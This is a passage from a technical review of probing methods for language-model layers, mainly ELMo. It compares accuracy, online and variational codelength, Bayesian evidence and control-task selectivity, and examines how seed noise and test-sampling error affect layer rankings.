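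A fifth of the way through the process, a linear probe on the best layer explained 84% of the variation in how balanced the final movement would be, compared with 72% for a linear probe on the estimate. Ghorbani then pooled the data from three runs, allowed nonlinear probes and tuned every probe in the same way. With these changes, the estimate explained 89% and the layer 86%, and adding the layer to the estimate did not improve the result.

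The amount of data also mattered. A pilot study with 256 movements gave the opposite result, which Ghorbani attributes to too little training data. The comparison is between a layer and an output, not two layers, but a ranking of layers by linear probes alone could go wrong in the same way.

### The best probe for each representation

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose a way to stop one choice of probe from deciding the result. They let each representation have the probe that suits it best. To choose that probe without rewarding memorisation, they use Bayesian model evidence, the probability that a kind of probe gave to all the labels before it had seen any of them:

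p(y | x, P) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

P is a kind of probe, such as an MLP with one hidden layer and a certain weight decay, and θ stands for its weights. The integral averages the probability of the labels over all values of θ, in proportion to their prior probability. A probe that is too simple never gives the labels a high probability. A probe that is too flexible can fit them with some weights, but it can also fit many other labels, so its average is low. The evidence is highest for a probe that is just flexible enough. A representation's score is the highest evidence of any probe in the set.

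The negative log2 of the evidence is a codelength. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels with an online code that updates after every label and averages over all possible probe weights instead of training a single probe.

The two calculations agree in a small example. Suppose a probe does not use the representation and has one parameter, *q*, the probability that a word is a noun. Every value of *q* between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance. If the first three words are all nouns, the evidence is the average of *q*³, which is 1/4, a codelength of 2 bits. The online calculation gives a noun a probability of 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one noun and 3/4 after two, and the product of these probabilities is also 1/4.

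The variational code also approximates the evidence. Its length is minus log2 of the evidence plus the divergence between Alice's distribution β and the exact posterior.

Immer and colleagues therefore measure much the same quantity as Voita and Titov, but they compare representations differently. Voita and Titov use the same probe on every layer. Immer and colleagues argue that this can be unfair, since a representation may score badly only because the probe doesn't suit it. Their set of probes contains linear models and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and training adjusts the weight decay to raise the model evidence.

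They tried this on 28 tasks. Most involved tagging words or labelling grammatical relations in six languages, and four were about the meaning of English text. On the word-level tasks they compared a multilingual BERT with fastText (an older set of word vectors built from pieces of words), with random vectors, and with vectors that only identified the word.

- Random vectors never scored higher than trained ones.
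- The best probe for trained representations was usually nonlinear on the word-level tasks. On two of the four English tasks it was always linear.
- fastText scored higher than BERT for tense, and for every word-tagging task in Turkish. BERT scored higher for case in every language tested except Turkish, and for grammatical relations in all six languages.
- Even a linear probe could overfit. With BERT and German part-of-speech tags, too little weight decay opened a gap between training loss and test loss, and the evidence fell.

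The first result means less than it might seem because the random vectors were drawn afresh for every word and so contained no information. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which did nearly as well as ELMo by accuracy, would have been a harder test.

The method reduces the dependence on the probe, but the score still depends on which probes are in the set. A set of only linear probes could give a different layer ranking from one that includes MLPs. The evidence is too hard to compute exactly for an MLP, so Immer and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution of plausible weights as a bell curve centred on the trained ones. Unlike the variational codelength, this estimate may be either too high or too low.

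Rankings by evidence also depend on the amount of data. Evidence is computed for a fixed set of labels and amounts to a codelength, so the order it gives can change as the dataset grows. In the parity example, it would switch from ranking the noisy bit first to ranking the raw string first at about 213 examples, as codelength does.

Immer and colleagues compared models, not layers, so they don't show how often the layers of one model would change rank if the probe were chosen freely for each layer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on ELMo, which allows a rough check. Layer 1 still has a shorter online code than layer 2 when each layer has its own best probe.

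## Why accuracy changes the order between seeds and codelength does not

ELMo's layers 1 and 2 may have changed places because accuracy is a flawed measure of what a layer encodes, as Voita and Titov argue, or because the layers are so close in accuracy that one run on 56,684 test words isn't enough to tell which is better. Codelength's stability could come from the use of log loss, from the much larger number of labels, or from a difference between the layers that accuracy doesn't measure.

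### The size of the gaps compared with chance

A test set is only a sample of the words a probe could face. If a probe's true accuracy is *p*, its accuracy on *n* independent words has a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.974 and *n* = 56,684, the standard error of a single accuracy is 0.067 percentage points, or about 38 words. The standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies is √2 times as large, about 0.095 points or 54 words.

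| Seed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Leader and gap | Gap in words | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.48% | 97.31% | layer 1 by 0.17 points | 96 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 97.38% | 97.48% | layer 2 by 0.10 points | 57 | 1.1 |

A gap usually has to be about two standard errors to count as evidence of a real difference, and neither gap is that large. Averaged over the two seeds, layer 1 leads by 0.035 points, or about 20 words.

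This calculation treats the two accuracies as independent, but both probes are tested on the same words and probably get many of the same hard ones wrong. Shared errors cancel out of the gap, so its true standard error is smaller. McNemar's test accounts for this overlap, and if the probes shared 700 errors, layer 1's lead with seed 1 would be significant under that test. With seed 0 and the same overlap, the layer 2 probe alone would be right on 785 words and the layer 1 probe alone on 728. Layer 2's lead would not be significant, because the statistic would be 2.1, below the threshold of 3.84.

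### Training noise and test-sampling error

Both seeds used the same test words, so the choice of test words can't have caused the flip. It came from training noise, since probes with different starting weights get different borderline words right. Test-sampling error adds further uncertainty, because another 56,684 words from the same source could give a different gap even without retraining the probes.

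Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, studied how these two kinds of error are related by training an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. With the longest training schedule, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on unlimited new images. The networks were therefore almost equally good, and most of the variation between seeds was luck on particular test images.

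For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a simple approximation for the variance of test accuracy between runs:

variance ≈ error rate / (2*n*)

The two-class formula fitted 511 two-class tasks very closely. With *k* classes, the proof gives only a minimum for the variance, the error rate divided by *nk*. For part-of-speech tagging with 2.6% errors, this means a standard deviation of at least 0.010 points. If most hard words involve a choice between two tags, the two-class formula is a better guide and gives 0.048 points, or 27 words. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.068 points.

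Between seeds 1 and 0, layer 1's accuracy changed by 0.10 points and layer 2's by 0.17, or 1.5 and 2.5 times that figure. These changes are rather large, but Voita and Titov picked this pair of seeds from ten possible pairs as an example of a flip, so ordinary training noise could plausibly have produced the flip.

Jordan found exceptions in which networks trained with different seeds truly differed in quality. This happened when training was short, when the test images came from a different source than the training images, and when a large version of BERT was fine-tuned, which was unstable. By contrast, a regularised linear model varied by less than 0.01 points between runs, because its loss has a single lowest point that every run approaches. A linear probe trained this way should rank layers in the same order with nearly every seed, but that order could still be wrong, because the test-sampling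 error would be as large as before.

Averaging over seeds reduces training noise but not test-sampling error, since every run uses the same test words. A paired test on one run measures the test-sampling error in the gap between two particular probes. If all seeds give probes of nearly equal quality, as in most of Jordan's experiments, the paired test also accounts for most of the training noise, because chance differences on borderline words affect the gap in the same way as chance in sampling those words. If quality varies between seeds, a researcher needs several runs in addition to the paired test. One way to account for both sources of error is to resample the seeds and the test sentences many times and count how often the average gap changes sign.

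### Log loss depends on the probe's confidence

Codelength may be stable because it is computed from log loss, which changes only slightly when the prediction for a borderline word switches between right and wrong. Suppose a new seed lowers the probability of the correct tag from 0.51 to 0.49 on 57 words. Accuracy falls by 0.10 points, which would be enough to reverse a close ranking. The log loss summed over the test set rises by only about 3 bits, from a total of roughly 6,500 bits at the average loss that Whitney and colleagues measured for layer 1.

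There is good evidence for this effect outside probing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared language models on 30 benchmarks, using both the usual score (such as accuracy) and bits per byte, the log loss of the correct answer divided by its length. For each benchmark they measured signal, the spread of scores across models, and noise, the variation in one model's score near the end of its training. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the ratio of signal to noise rose from 9.8 with accuracy to 35.9 with bits per byte. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose from 1.2 to 7.0.

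Rankings also became more reliable. Heineman and colleagues ranked small models trained on different datasets and checked whether larger models trained on the same datasets came out in the same order. Using bits per byte improved the agreement on 90% of the benchmarks. On the 30-benchmark average, the share of pairs in the same order rose from 77.0% to 83.7%.

The study's noise measure comes from successive snapshots of a single training run, but across benchmarks it correlated strongly with the variation between ten random initialisations (R² = 0.82). More importantly, the gains were largest on tasks that small models could hardly solve, whereas the ELMo probes are right about 97% of the time. The study makes it likely that log loss gives steadier rankings than accuracy, but it can't show how much of the effect on ELMo comes from log loss.

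### Codelength adds up many more labels

Voita and Titov measured accuracy on the test set but codelength on the training set. The online code uses probes to predict about 949,000 labels, nearly 17 times the number of test words. Measuring accuracy on those labels instead would reduce the standard error of the gap between two layers from 0.095 points to about 0.023, assuming similar accuracy, so a lead of 0.17 points would be about seven standard errors.

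The layers' online codelengths differ by 19 kilobits. This difference would be only two standard errors if the log loss of individual words had a standard deviation of almost 7 bits. That is implausible, because the average loss is about 0.1 bits and even a uniform guess among all 45 tags gives a loss of only 5.5 bits.

The online code also averages over several trained probes. One probe predicts half of the labels, another a quarter and another an eighth, so this helps only about as much as averaging three probes with equal weight. The averaging can't be essential, because the variational code uses a single probe and still kept layers 1 and 2 well apart in all ten probe settings. The variational code does share the online code's other advantage, which is that it covers all 950,028 training labels.

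### Probes learn faster from layer 1

The layers may also differ more in how quickly probes learn from them than in the probes' final performance, and only codelength reflects how quickly they learn.

Whitney and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much slower learning adds to codelength. With 474,838 words, the codelength was 12,800 nats longer for layer 2 than for layer 1. The final losses were 0.09 nats per word for layer 2 and 0.08 for layer 1. Multiplying the difference by the number of words gives about 4,700 nats of data codelength. The other 8,100 nats are model codelength, which reflects slower learning. Because the published losses are rounded, the data part could be anything from 0 to 9,500 nats, so slower learning accounts for at least a quarter of the gap and probably for more than half.

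Voita and Titov show the separate data and model codelengths only in charts, but the sizes of their pruned probes fit this explanation. The layer 2 probe kept about 61,000 weights and the layer 1 probe about 40,000, so predicting the tags from layer 2 took a larger probe.

If learning speed is the main reason, codelength measures something that accuracy does not, rather than the same thing more precisely, and adding seeds would not make accuracy show the same difference.

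### An experiment that would separate the reasons

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that separates these explanations. Such an experiment would need many seeds and four scores for each layer, with each score differing from the previous one mainly in one respect.

| Score | What changes from the row above | Labels scored |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | | 56,684 |
| Log loss on the test set | confidence counts | 56,684 |
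| Log loss on the last block of the online code | more labels | about 475,000 |
| Full online codelength | learning speed counts | 950,028 |

If the layer order were already stable across seeds in the second row, log loss would be enough to explain the result. If it became stable only in the third row, the number of labels would be the likely reason. If it changed between seeds in every row except the last, the reason would be learning speed.

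Whitney and colleagues' final losses, averaged over four seeds, came closest to the second row. But they don't report the spread between seeds, and because of rounding the true gap could be between almost nothing and 0.02 nats. The full comparison would take little compute, since their ELMo experiment, with three layers and many dataset sizes, took about an hour on one GPU.

### Cases where codelength does no better

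In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) found a case where codelength separated models less clearly than an ordinary score. They asked whether language models have to learn grammar to predict words well. One of their models was CoVe, which takes its word representations from a network trained to translate English into German. They removed more and more of its weights, producing a series of models with steadily worse translation loss, and probed each for its knowledge of phrases.

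Among the better models, the probe's F1 score showed no significant relation to the model's own loss. Nikoulina and colleagues then measured online codelength, which they expected might show differences in how hard the information was to extract, but codelengths were indistinguishable across an even wider range of models. Across the whole series, worse models still had longer codes.

This is evidence that codelength does not always give a finer ranking than other scores. It is weaker evidence that codelength failed to detect a real difference, because nobody knows whether those models differed in what they encoded about phrases. Each representation also included older word vectors that the pruning left untouched, which may have hidden some of the damage. The study compared models, not layers, and did not repeat the probes with different seeds.

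Whitney and colleagues warn more generally that codelength can vary a lot on small datasets, partly because it depends on the order of the examples. For example, Voita and Titov's smallest task, naming the relation between two phrases, has 19 labels and 6,851 training examples, so the first block of the online code contains only about seven examples. The first probe is therefore trained on at most seven of the 19 relations, and the order of the examples determines which ones. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over reshuffles and training their first probe on 10% of the data.

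With 461 words of the treebank, the codelengths of layers 1 and 2 were only about 8.5 nats apart. One confident mistake, in which the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 1%, adds 4.6 nats to the codelength, so two would be enough to close the gap.

### Which explanation fits which gaps

Voita and Titov's other experiments provide a wider check. They probed a second ELMo model on seven tasks, with one run for each layer. The table gives their accuracies and online codelengths for the trained model, and the accuracy gap in standard errors, calculated as before.

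| Task | Test examples | Accuracy, layers 1 / 2 | Gap in standard errors | Online code, layers 1 / 2 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 212,121 | 97.8 / 97.5 | 6 | 192 / 216 |
| Type of phrase | 190,535 | 86.4 / 85.1 | 11 | 570 / 680 |
| Grammatical relation | 25,049 | 94.0 / 92.8 | 5 | 74 / 82 |
| Role in an event (who did what) | 61,716 | 91.9 / 90.2 | 10 | 212 / 245 |
| Whether two phrases mean the same thing or person | 27,800 | 92.9 / 92.2 | 3 | 51 / 55 |
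| Type of name | 12,586 | 95.0 / 95.3 | 1.1 | 27 / 26 |
| Relation between two phrases | 2,717 | 75.2 / 77.0 | 1.6 | 8.8 / 8.6 |

On the first five tasks, the accuracy gap is at least three standard errors, and both measures rank layer 1 first. On the last two, layer 2 leads in accuracy by less than two standard errors, and the online codelengths are within about 4% of each other. Accuracy and online codelength never give opposite orders on these tasks. Accuracy also ranks layer 1 clearly first for part of speech on a test set with nearly four times as many words as the treebank's, although the model, text and probe are different.

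The layers were therefore probably too close for accuracy to separate in the run where their order flipped. It makes sense to treat any gap below about 0.2 points on the treebank's test set as a tie. With the other nine probe settings, layer 1 leads by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is four to seven standard errors and enough to rank the layers by accuracy. These calculations don't include differences in quality between seeds, so repeated runs would still be worthwhile.

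The same reasoning applies to codelength. If the log loss of individual words has a standard deviation of 1 bit, which is probably too high, then two standard errors on the treebank's training set come to about 2.8 kilobits, or 3% of layer 1's codelength. The measured gap between layers 1 and 2 is much larger, at 19 kilobits, but Fayyaz and colleagues found gaps of around 0.1% between some of XLNet's layers, well under that 3%. On a smaller dataset of 20,000 labels, with the same gap per label, layers 1 and 2 would be only two standard errors apart.

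## Whether different compression methods rank layers alike

If a gap in codelength reflects a real difference between two layers, it should appear under both the variational and online codes. Voita and Titov say that the two codes "agree in results". The codes did agree on the Penn Treebank, where layer 1 had the shorter code under both in all ten probe settings. Their experiment on seven tasks is a harder test because some of the gaps between layers are much smaller.

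### The two codes on seven tasks

The table gives codelengths in kilobits for layers 1 and 2 of the trained ELMo. The last two columns are for layer 2 of the version with random weights above layer 0. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Task | Variational code, layers 1 / 2 | Online code, layers 1 / 2 | Variational code, random layer 2 | Online code, random layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 209 / 252 | 192 / 216 | 273 | 294 |
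| Type of phrase | 603 / 719 | 570 / 680 | 875 | 1,074 |
| Grammatical relation | 80 / 94 | 74 / 82 | 103 | 106 |
| Role in an event | 228 / 272 | 212 / 245 | 306 | 363 |
| Whether two phrases mean the same thing or person | 50.3 / 56.8 | 51 / 55 | 54.3 | 65 |
| Type of name | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 | 34 | 35 |
| Relation between two phrases | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 | 9.7 | 11.7 |

On the first five tasks, both codes rank layer 1 first, and layer 2's code is 8% to 21% longer. On the last two, the variational code still ranks layer 1 first, but the online code ranks layer 2 first. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all the tasks, which holds for their variational codelengths but not their online ones.

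The two codes conflict less than they appear to in the table. For types of name, most of the 1-kilobit gap between the layers' online codelengths comes from rounding. Voita and Titov also report compression, which under the online code is 19.8 for layer 1 and 19.9 for layer 2, so the codelengths differ by at most about 0.3 kilobits, or 1%. If the log loss of individual labels has a standard deviation of 1 bit, two standard errors are about 1 kilobit, so the layers are tied. Under the variational code, compression is 19.3 for layer 1 and 17.7 for layer 2, a gap of about 9%. The codes therefore still differ on this task, because only the variational code puts one layer clearly ahead.

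For relations between phrases, the gap is 0.4 kilobits with the variational code and 0.2 with the online code. Two standard errors would be about 0.23 kilobits on the same assumption. The true value of two standard errors is probably higher, because labels in this task take about 1.3 bits each to encode, far more than part-of-speech tags. The online gap is too small to rank the layers, and the variational gap may be too small as well. Runs with several seeds would help settle this, but Voita and Titov report none for these tasks.

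Accuracy ranks the layers in the same order as the online code on both tasks, with layer 2 ahead by 0.3 points for names and 1.8 for relations. This agreement is weak support for the online code because both scores come from the standard probe. The variational code uses a different probe, whose accuracy was almost the same on both layers for names (94.95% and 94.93%). For relations, that probe was slightly more accurate on layer 2 (71.6%) than on layer 1 (71.1%), even though layer 1 had the shorter variational code.

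### A random layer with a shorter code than a trained one

The clearest problem is in the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing or person. With the variational code, the labels take 56.8 kilobits using layer 2 of the trained model but only 54.3 using layer 2 of the randomly initialized one. With the online code they take 55 and 65, so the trained layer does much better. Voita and Titov argue that a good probing score should rate a trained model much better than an untrained one, and the variational code does not do that here.

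A possible reason is that the variational probe failed to use some of the information that a standard probe could extract from the trained layer 2. On that layer, the variational probe was 90.3% accurate, compared with 92.2% for the standard probe. On the random layer 2, the two probes were about equally accurate, at 90.5% and 90.4%.

The variational probe was less accurate than the standard one on both trained layers in all seven tasks. On five of them, the loss of accuracy was clearly larger on layer 2. For relations between phrases, for example, it was 4.1 points on layer 1 and 5.4 on layer 2. On the other two tasks, part of speech and roles in an event, the difference between the layers was within rounding error. Layer 2 may need a more complicated probe, in which case its longer code reflects a real difference between the layers. But the variational training may also have worked less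 well on layer 2, which would make that layer look worse than it is.

How much training appears to improve a layer also depends on the code. The online code is 18% to 58% longer for the randomly initialized layer 2 than for the trained one, depending on the task, while the variational code ranges from 4% shorter to 22% longer.

### Why the codes can disagree

The online code is longer when the probe needs many examples, and the variational code is longer when the probe needs precise or unusual weights. A layer can therefore do better under one code than under the other.

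The choice of prior can affect a ranking in ways that have little to do with the information in a layer. Suppose two layers hold the same vectors, except that those in one layer are a tenth as long. A linear probe on the shorter vectors needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions. Under a standard normal prior, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 would take 3.3 bits to encode, while the scaled-up weight, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, would take about 72.

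The method of Louizos and colleagues, which Voita and Titov used, is less sensitive to this. With its log-uniform prior, the penalty on a unit's scale depends only on the ratio of variance to squared mean, which stays the same when the scale is multiplied by ten. Louizos and colleagues' other prior, the half-Cauchy, favours a particular size of weight but penalises large weights far less than a normal prior does. Voita and Titov don't say which prior they chose. The online code has no explicit prior, though the length of the vectors could still affect how quickly its probes learn.

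Compression methods can also disagree because the variational code is approximate, so its length is only an upper bound on the Bayesian codelength, as *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) explains. The ranking is unaffected if the gap between the two is the same for every layer, but a layer whose posterior is harder to approximate gets a longer code for a reason unrelated to what it encodes.

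Voita and Titov also trained the two kinds of probe differently. On the seven tasks, the standard probe had 30% dropout and a stopping rule based on the development set, while the variational probe had no dropout and trained for at least 200 passes through the data. A difference between the codes may therefore come partly from the training, not only from each code's method of counting bits.

### Much larger disagreements on images

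Blier and Ollivier found that the variational code was far longer than the online code when they trained networks to classify images. They tried several networks with each code and reported the shortest codelength.

| Dataset | Uniform code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 199 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |

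(The paper's text gives 24.1 kilobits, not 22.2, for the variational code on MNIST.) The two codes also favoured different networks, with the shortest variational codes coming from small networks and the shortest online codes from much deeper ones. On CIFAR-10, choosing the network with the shortest variational code would have given 66.5% accuracy on test images, compared with 93.3% for the network with the shortest online code.

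This surprised Blier and Ollivier because the codes should be almost equally long in theory. With enough data and under strong assumptions, the Bayesian code and a version of the online code both have a length of about

*n* H(y | x) + (*d*/2) log2 *n*

where *n* is the number of labels, H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains about a label once its input is known, and *d* is the number of weights. One of the assumptions is that the labels really follow some setting of the network's weights. The formula is also a poor guide to probes. The pruned treebank probe for layer 1 kept about 40,000 weights, so the second term alone would be nearly 400 kilobits, but the whole variational code took only 85.

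Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible causes:

- training may not have found the best distribution over the weights
- even the best distribution of the kind they allowed, with an independent normal distribution for each weight, may have been far from the exact posterior
- the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the online code

They doubted that the prior was to blame, since normal priors with various spreads gave similar results.

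Voita and Titov found no such gap between the codes. On the treebank, their variational code was even slightly shorter than their online one. They guess that Blier and Ollivier's result came from the particular variational method used, which is plausible because Blier and Ollivier did not try a prior that removes whole units. The networks could also explain the difference, since a probe starts from vectors that a language model has already computed and so has much less to learn than a network that starts from pixels. Running both variational methods on the same probes would separate these explanations, but Voita and Titov don't report such a test.

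Some researchers are wary of the variational code because of this problem. Sun and colleagues, who use the online code, note that variational codelengths depend strongly on the prior and the approximation.

### Newer versions of the online code

Many researchers still use the online code as Voita and Titov described it. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), for example, retrains a probe on growing blocks of data to measure how well models of word formation encode features of speech sounds.

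Researchers report the results in different ways, however. *Probing Subphonemes* reports compression, so higher is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* reports the inverse, the online codelength divided by the uniform one, so lower is better. Space saving is 1 minus that ratio. All three scores put layers in the same order, but they make the gaps between layers look very different. On the treebank, ELMo's layers 1 and 2 score 53 and 44 on compression, 0.019 and 0.023 on the inverse, and 0.981 and 0.977 on space saving. Two layers with nearly equal space saving can therefore have codelengths that differ by about a fifth.

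#### Starting from 10% of the data

Sun and colleagues train their probe on 10% of the data. They then encode the rest in groups of ten labels, updating the same probe after each group. They repeat the process on ten random reshuffles and average the results.

Averaging over ten reshuffles should cut the noise caused by example order to about a third of its original level. It doesn't remove the uncertainty from having a limited set of examples, because every reshuffle uses the same ones.

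Starting from 10% of the data avoids the erratic first probes of the usual schedule, but it also discards information about early learning. The first labels add the same codelength whichever layer is probed, so the total doesn't reflect how easy a layer is to learn from in that part of the data. An experiment by Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, shows how much this could matter. They made 100,000 colour images, each with one handwritten digit in red, another in green and a third in blue, and labelled each image with its red digit. They compared networks that received only the red channel, red and green, or all three.

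After training on all the data, the networks performed almost equally well on new images. The online code was about 300 nats shorter for the network that received only red, because the others took longer to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits. Most of this difference came from the first 2,000 or so images. A code that started from 10% of the data, or 10,000 images, would have left out most of the difference and might have shown no gap between the networks. The same could happen with two layers that differ mainly in how quickly a probe learns from them.

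Sun and colleagues used their version to compare methods of explaining a model's answers, not to compare layers. It gave similar results to an estimate of mutual information, which is reassuring for that purpose, but they did not compare it with the usual schedule.

#### Updating one probe with replayed examples

Bornschein and colleagues also developed a way to compute the online code without repeatedly retraining from scratch. It uses a single network and works through the data in order.

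1. The network predicts the next few labels, and their log loss is added to the codelength.
2. The network trains on those examples.
3. It also trains on older examples, which come from several "replay streams". Each stream is a pointer that moves through the data from the beginning and occasionally jumps back to the start.
4. The process repeats until the data runs out.

If the chance of a jump is 1/*t* after *t* examples, all earlier examples are about equally likely to be replayed. Because the network learns continuously, the code doesn't have the large steps of the usual schedule.

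With this and some other improvements to training, Bornschein and colleagues got a codelength of 22,100 nats on CIFAR-10, compared with 31,400 for Blier and Ollivier. The method usually gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch for the same amount of computation. But on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, retraining gave shorter codes when plenty of computation was available. Bornschein and colleagues suspect this was due to a known problem in which a network already trained on part of the data ends up predicting less well than one trained from scratch on all of it.

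This could change a layer ranking if it affects some layers more than others. For instance, an MLP might first learn each word's usual tag and then have trouble learning to use context. Linear probes should be less prone to this because their log loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied replay streams to the layers of Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series. They trained linear probes to tell whether a wave's frequency was above or below a threshold. Space saving was close to 1 at all four internal blocks they probed and lower at the output layer. Accuracy was also near perfect at the four blocks and lower at the output layer, where it averaged 95.7%.

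Both scores therefore rank the output layer worst, but this is an easy case. The four blocks are nearly tied, and space saving would hide even a sizeable relative difference between their codelengths. Pagani and colleagues also ran 100 trials to find the probe settings with the shortest code, a search that Voita and Titov hoped codelength would make unnecessary.

Nobody seems to have compared these newer versions with the usual online code on the same layers, so their effect on layer rankings is unknown. A good first test would be to compare them on ELMo, using the tasks of classifying names and relations between phrases, because the existing codes already rank its layers differently on these tasks.

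## What a stable ranking shows about where a model encodes information

A layer ranking can be perfectly repeatable without showing where a model encodes information. For example, scoring each layer by its number would give the same ranking with every seed, probe setting and dataset, but the ranking would be no evidence about where the model encodes parts of speech. Codelength is far more informative than a layer's number, but its stability across seeds is only evidence that the measurement is repeatable.

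In Voita and Titov's experiment, random tags took fewer bits to encode from layer 1 of ELMo than from layer 2 in every probe setting. Codelength therefore ranks the layers consistently even for a property that the experimenters invented and that ELMo never learned. Whether the ranking for real tags means that layer 1 encodes parts of speech better depends on what "encodes" means.

### Three senses of "encodes"

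Researchers use the word for three different claims:

- **Presence:** someone with unlimited data and computing power could work out the label from the layer's vectors.
- **Ease of extraction:** a simple probe can find the label, or a probe can learn to find it from few examples.
- **Use:** the model's later computations depend on the information, so altering it would change the output.

A model can encode information that a simple probe can't extract or that the model doesn't use. For example, its representation of a film review may contain enough information to work out how many commas the review had, but a simple probe might fail to recover that number, and the model might never use it.

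### Why presence cannot rank layers

As Whitney and colleagues point out, no representation can have more mutual information with a label than the raw text does. The reason is a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let *s* be a sentence, *h* the vectors that a layer computes from it, and *y* a label. Since *h* depends only on *s*, the mutual information between sentence and label splits into two parts:

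I(y; s) = I(y; h) + I(y; s | h)

The last term is the information about the label that the sentence still adds once *h* is known. It can't be negative, so I(y; h) is never larger than I(y; s). The same argument applies to each layer and the one below it, so no layer could rank above an earlier one by presence.

If a layer gives every sentence different vectors, it loses no information and the last term is zero. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a function that assigns each sentence its own whole number. These numbers would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but they would be useless in practice.

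Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that probing should be seen as estimating mutual information, and they pointed out this consequence themselves. On that view, researchers should use the most powerful probe available, since a weaker one only makes the estimate worse. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues concluded from the inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality but conclude that mutual information is the wrong target, because a model is useful when it makes a property easier to extract, even though it adds no information.

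The inequality applies to all of a sentence's vectors taken together, but most probes read the vector of a single word, which can gain information from neighbouring words. For example, ELMo's layer-1 vector for "rental" depends on whether the next word is "equipment", so it can contain more information about the word's tag than the layer-0 vector does. Layers 1 and 2 both depend on the whole sentence, so there is much less reason to expect their vectors to differ in how much information they contain.

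### Which claim each score supports

All the scores can support a claim that the vectors contain information about the labels. If a probe predicts labels for new words better than it could from the label frequencies alone, the vectors must contain some information about the labels. A poor score doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different probe might find it.

Ranking layers by accuracy or codelength compares how easily a probe can extract information from each layer. Selectivity partly reflects ease of extraction, but it also depends on how easily the probe can recognise words.

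None of the three scores measures whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, and the model never receives the probe's output. Evidence of use has to come from experiments that change the model's internal vectors and measure the effect on its behaviour.

### Subtracting the control task from codelength

Layer 1 of ELMo ranks above layer 2 for part of speech in most runs when scored by accuracy, and in all runs when scored by codelength. Layer 2 ranks first when scored by selectivity. The selectivity and codelength rankings don't necessarily conflict, because the two scores differ in more than one way. For example, selectivity subtracts accuracy on a control task, and the usual codelength does not.

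We can apply the same subtraction to codelength using Voita and Titov's figures. Because shorter codes are better, we subtract the codelength for real tags from the codelength for random tags. All codelengths are in kilobits.

| Code and layer | Random tags | Real tags | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, layer 0 | 302 | 173 | 129 | 1.7 |
| Online, layer 1 | 515 | 96 | 419 | 5.4 |
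| Online, layer 2 | 717 | 115 | 602 | 6.2 |
| Variational, layer 0 | 267 | 163 | 104 | 1.6 |
| Variational, layer 1 | 470 | 85 | 385 | 5.5 |
| Variational, layer 2 | 612 | 103 | 509 | 5.9 |

Layer 2 now ranks first under both codes, and dividing instead of subtracting gives the same order. The order also holds for a much smaller probe with two hidden layers of 50 units, where the online difference is 688 kilobits for layer 1 and 891 for layer 2. The conflict over ELMo therefore depends on whether the researcher subtracts a baseline, since accuracy and codelength both put layer 1 first without the control task and layer 2 first with it.

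We can't use stability to decide which order is right. The layers differ by 19 kilobits before the subtraction and 183 after it. The 183-kilobit gap would very probably remain with a different seed, so the rankings before and after the subtraction would both be stable but have opposite orders.

### What the subtraction measures

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, offer a theoretical reason to subtract. They start by splitting a probe's average log loss into three parts:

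log loss = H(y) − I(y; x) + KL(p‖q)

The first two terms are the labels' entropy and their mutual information with the representation *x*. The last is the distance between the true probabilities *p* and the probe's probabilities *q*. A low loss can come from a representation that is rich in information or from a probe that has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang were worried about this ambiguity.

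Writing the same equation for random labels *c* and subtracting gives

I(y; x) − I(c; x) + (KL for random labels − KL for real labels) + a constant

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels are independent of the representation, so I(c; x) is zero. If the probe also fits both tasks about equally well, the difference is close to the mutual information plus a constant.

That assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where a word's identity determines its tag. On ELMo's layer 1, Voita and Titov's probe predicted 91.9% of the random tags correctly, which would be impossible if the tags were independent of the vectors. The missing term is therefore large, and it may differ between layers.

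Layer 2's lead in the ELMo figures comes entirely from the control task. Layer 2 needs 19 kilobits more than layer 1 to encode the real tags and 202 kilobits more to encode the random ones. It ranks first when the real codelength is subtracted from the control codelength only because words are harder to recognise from it.

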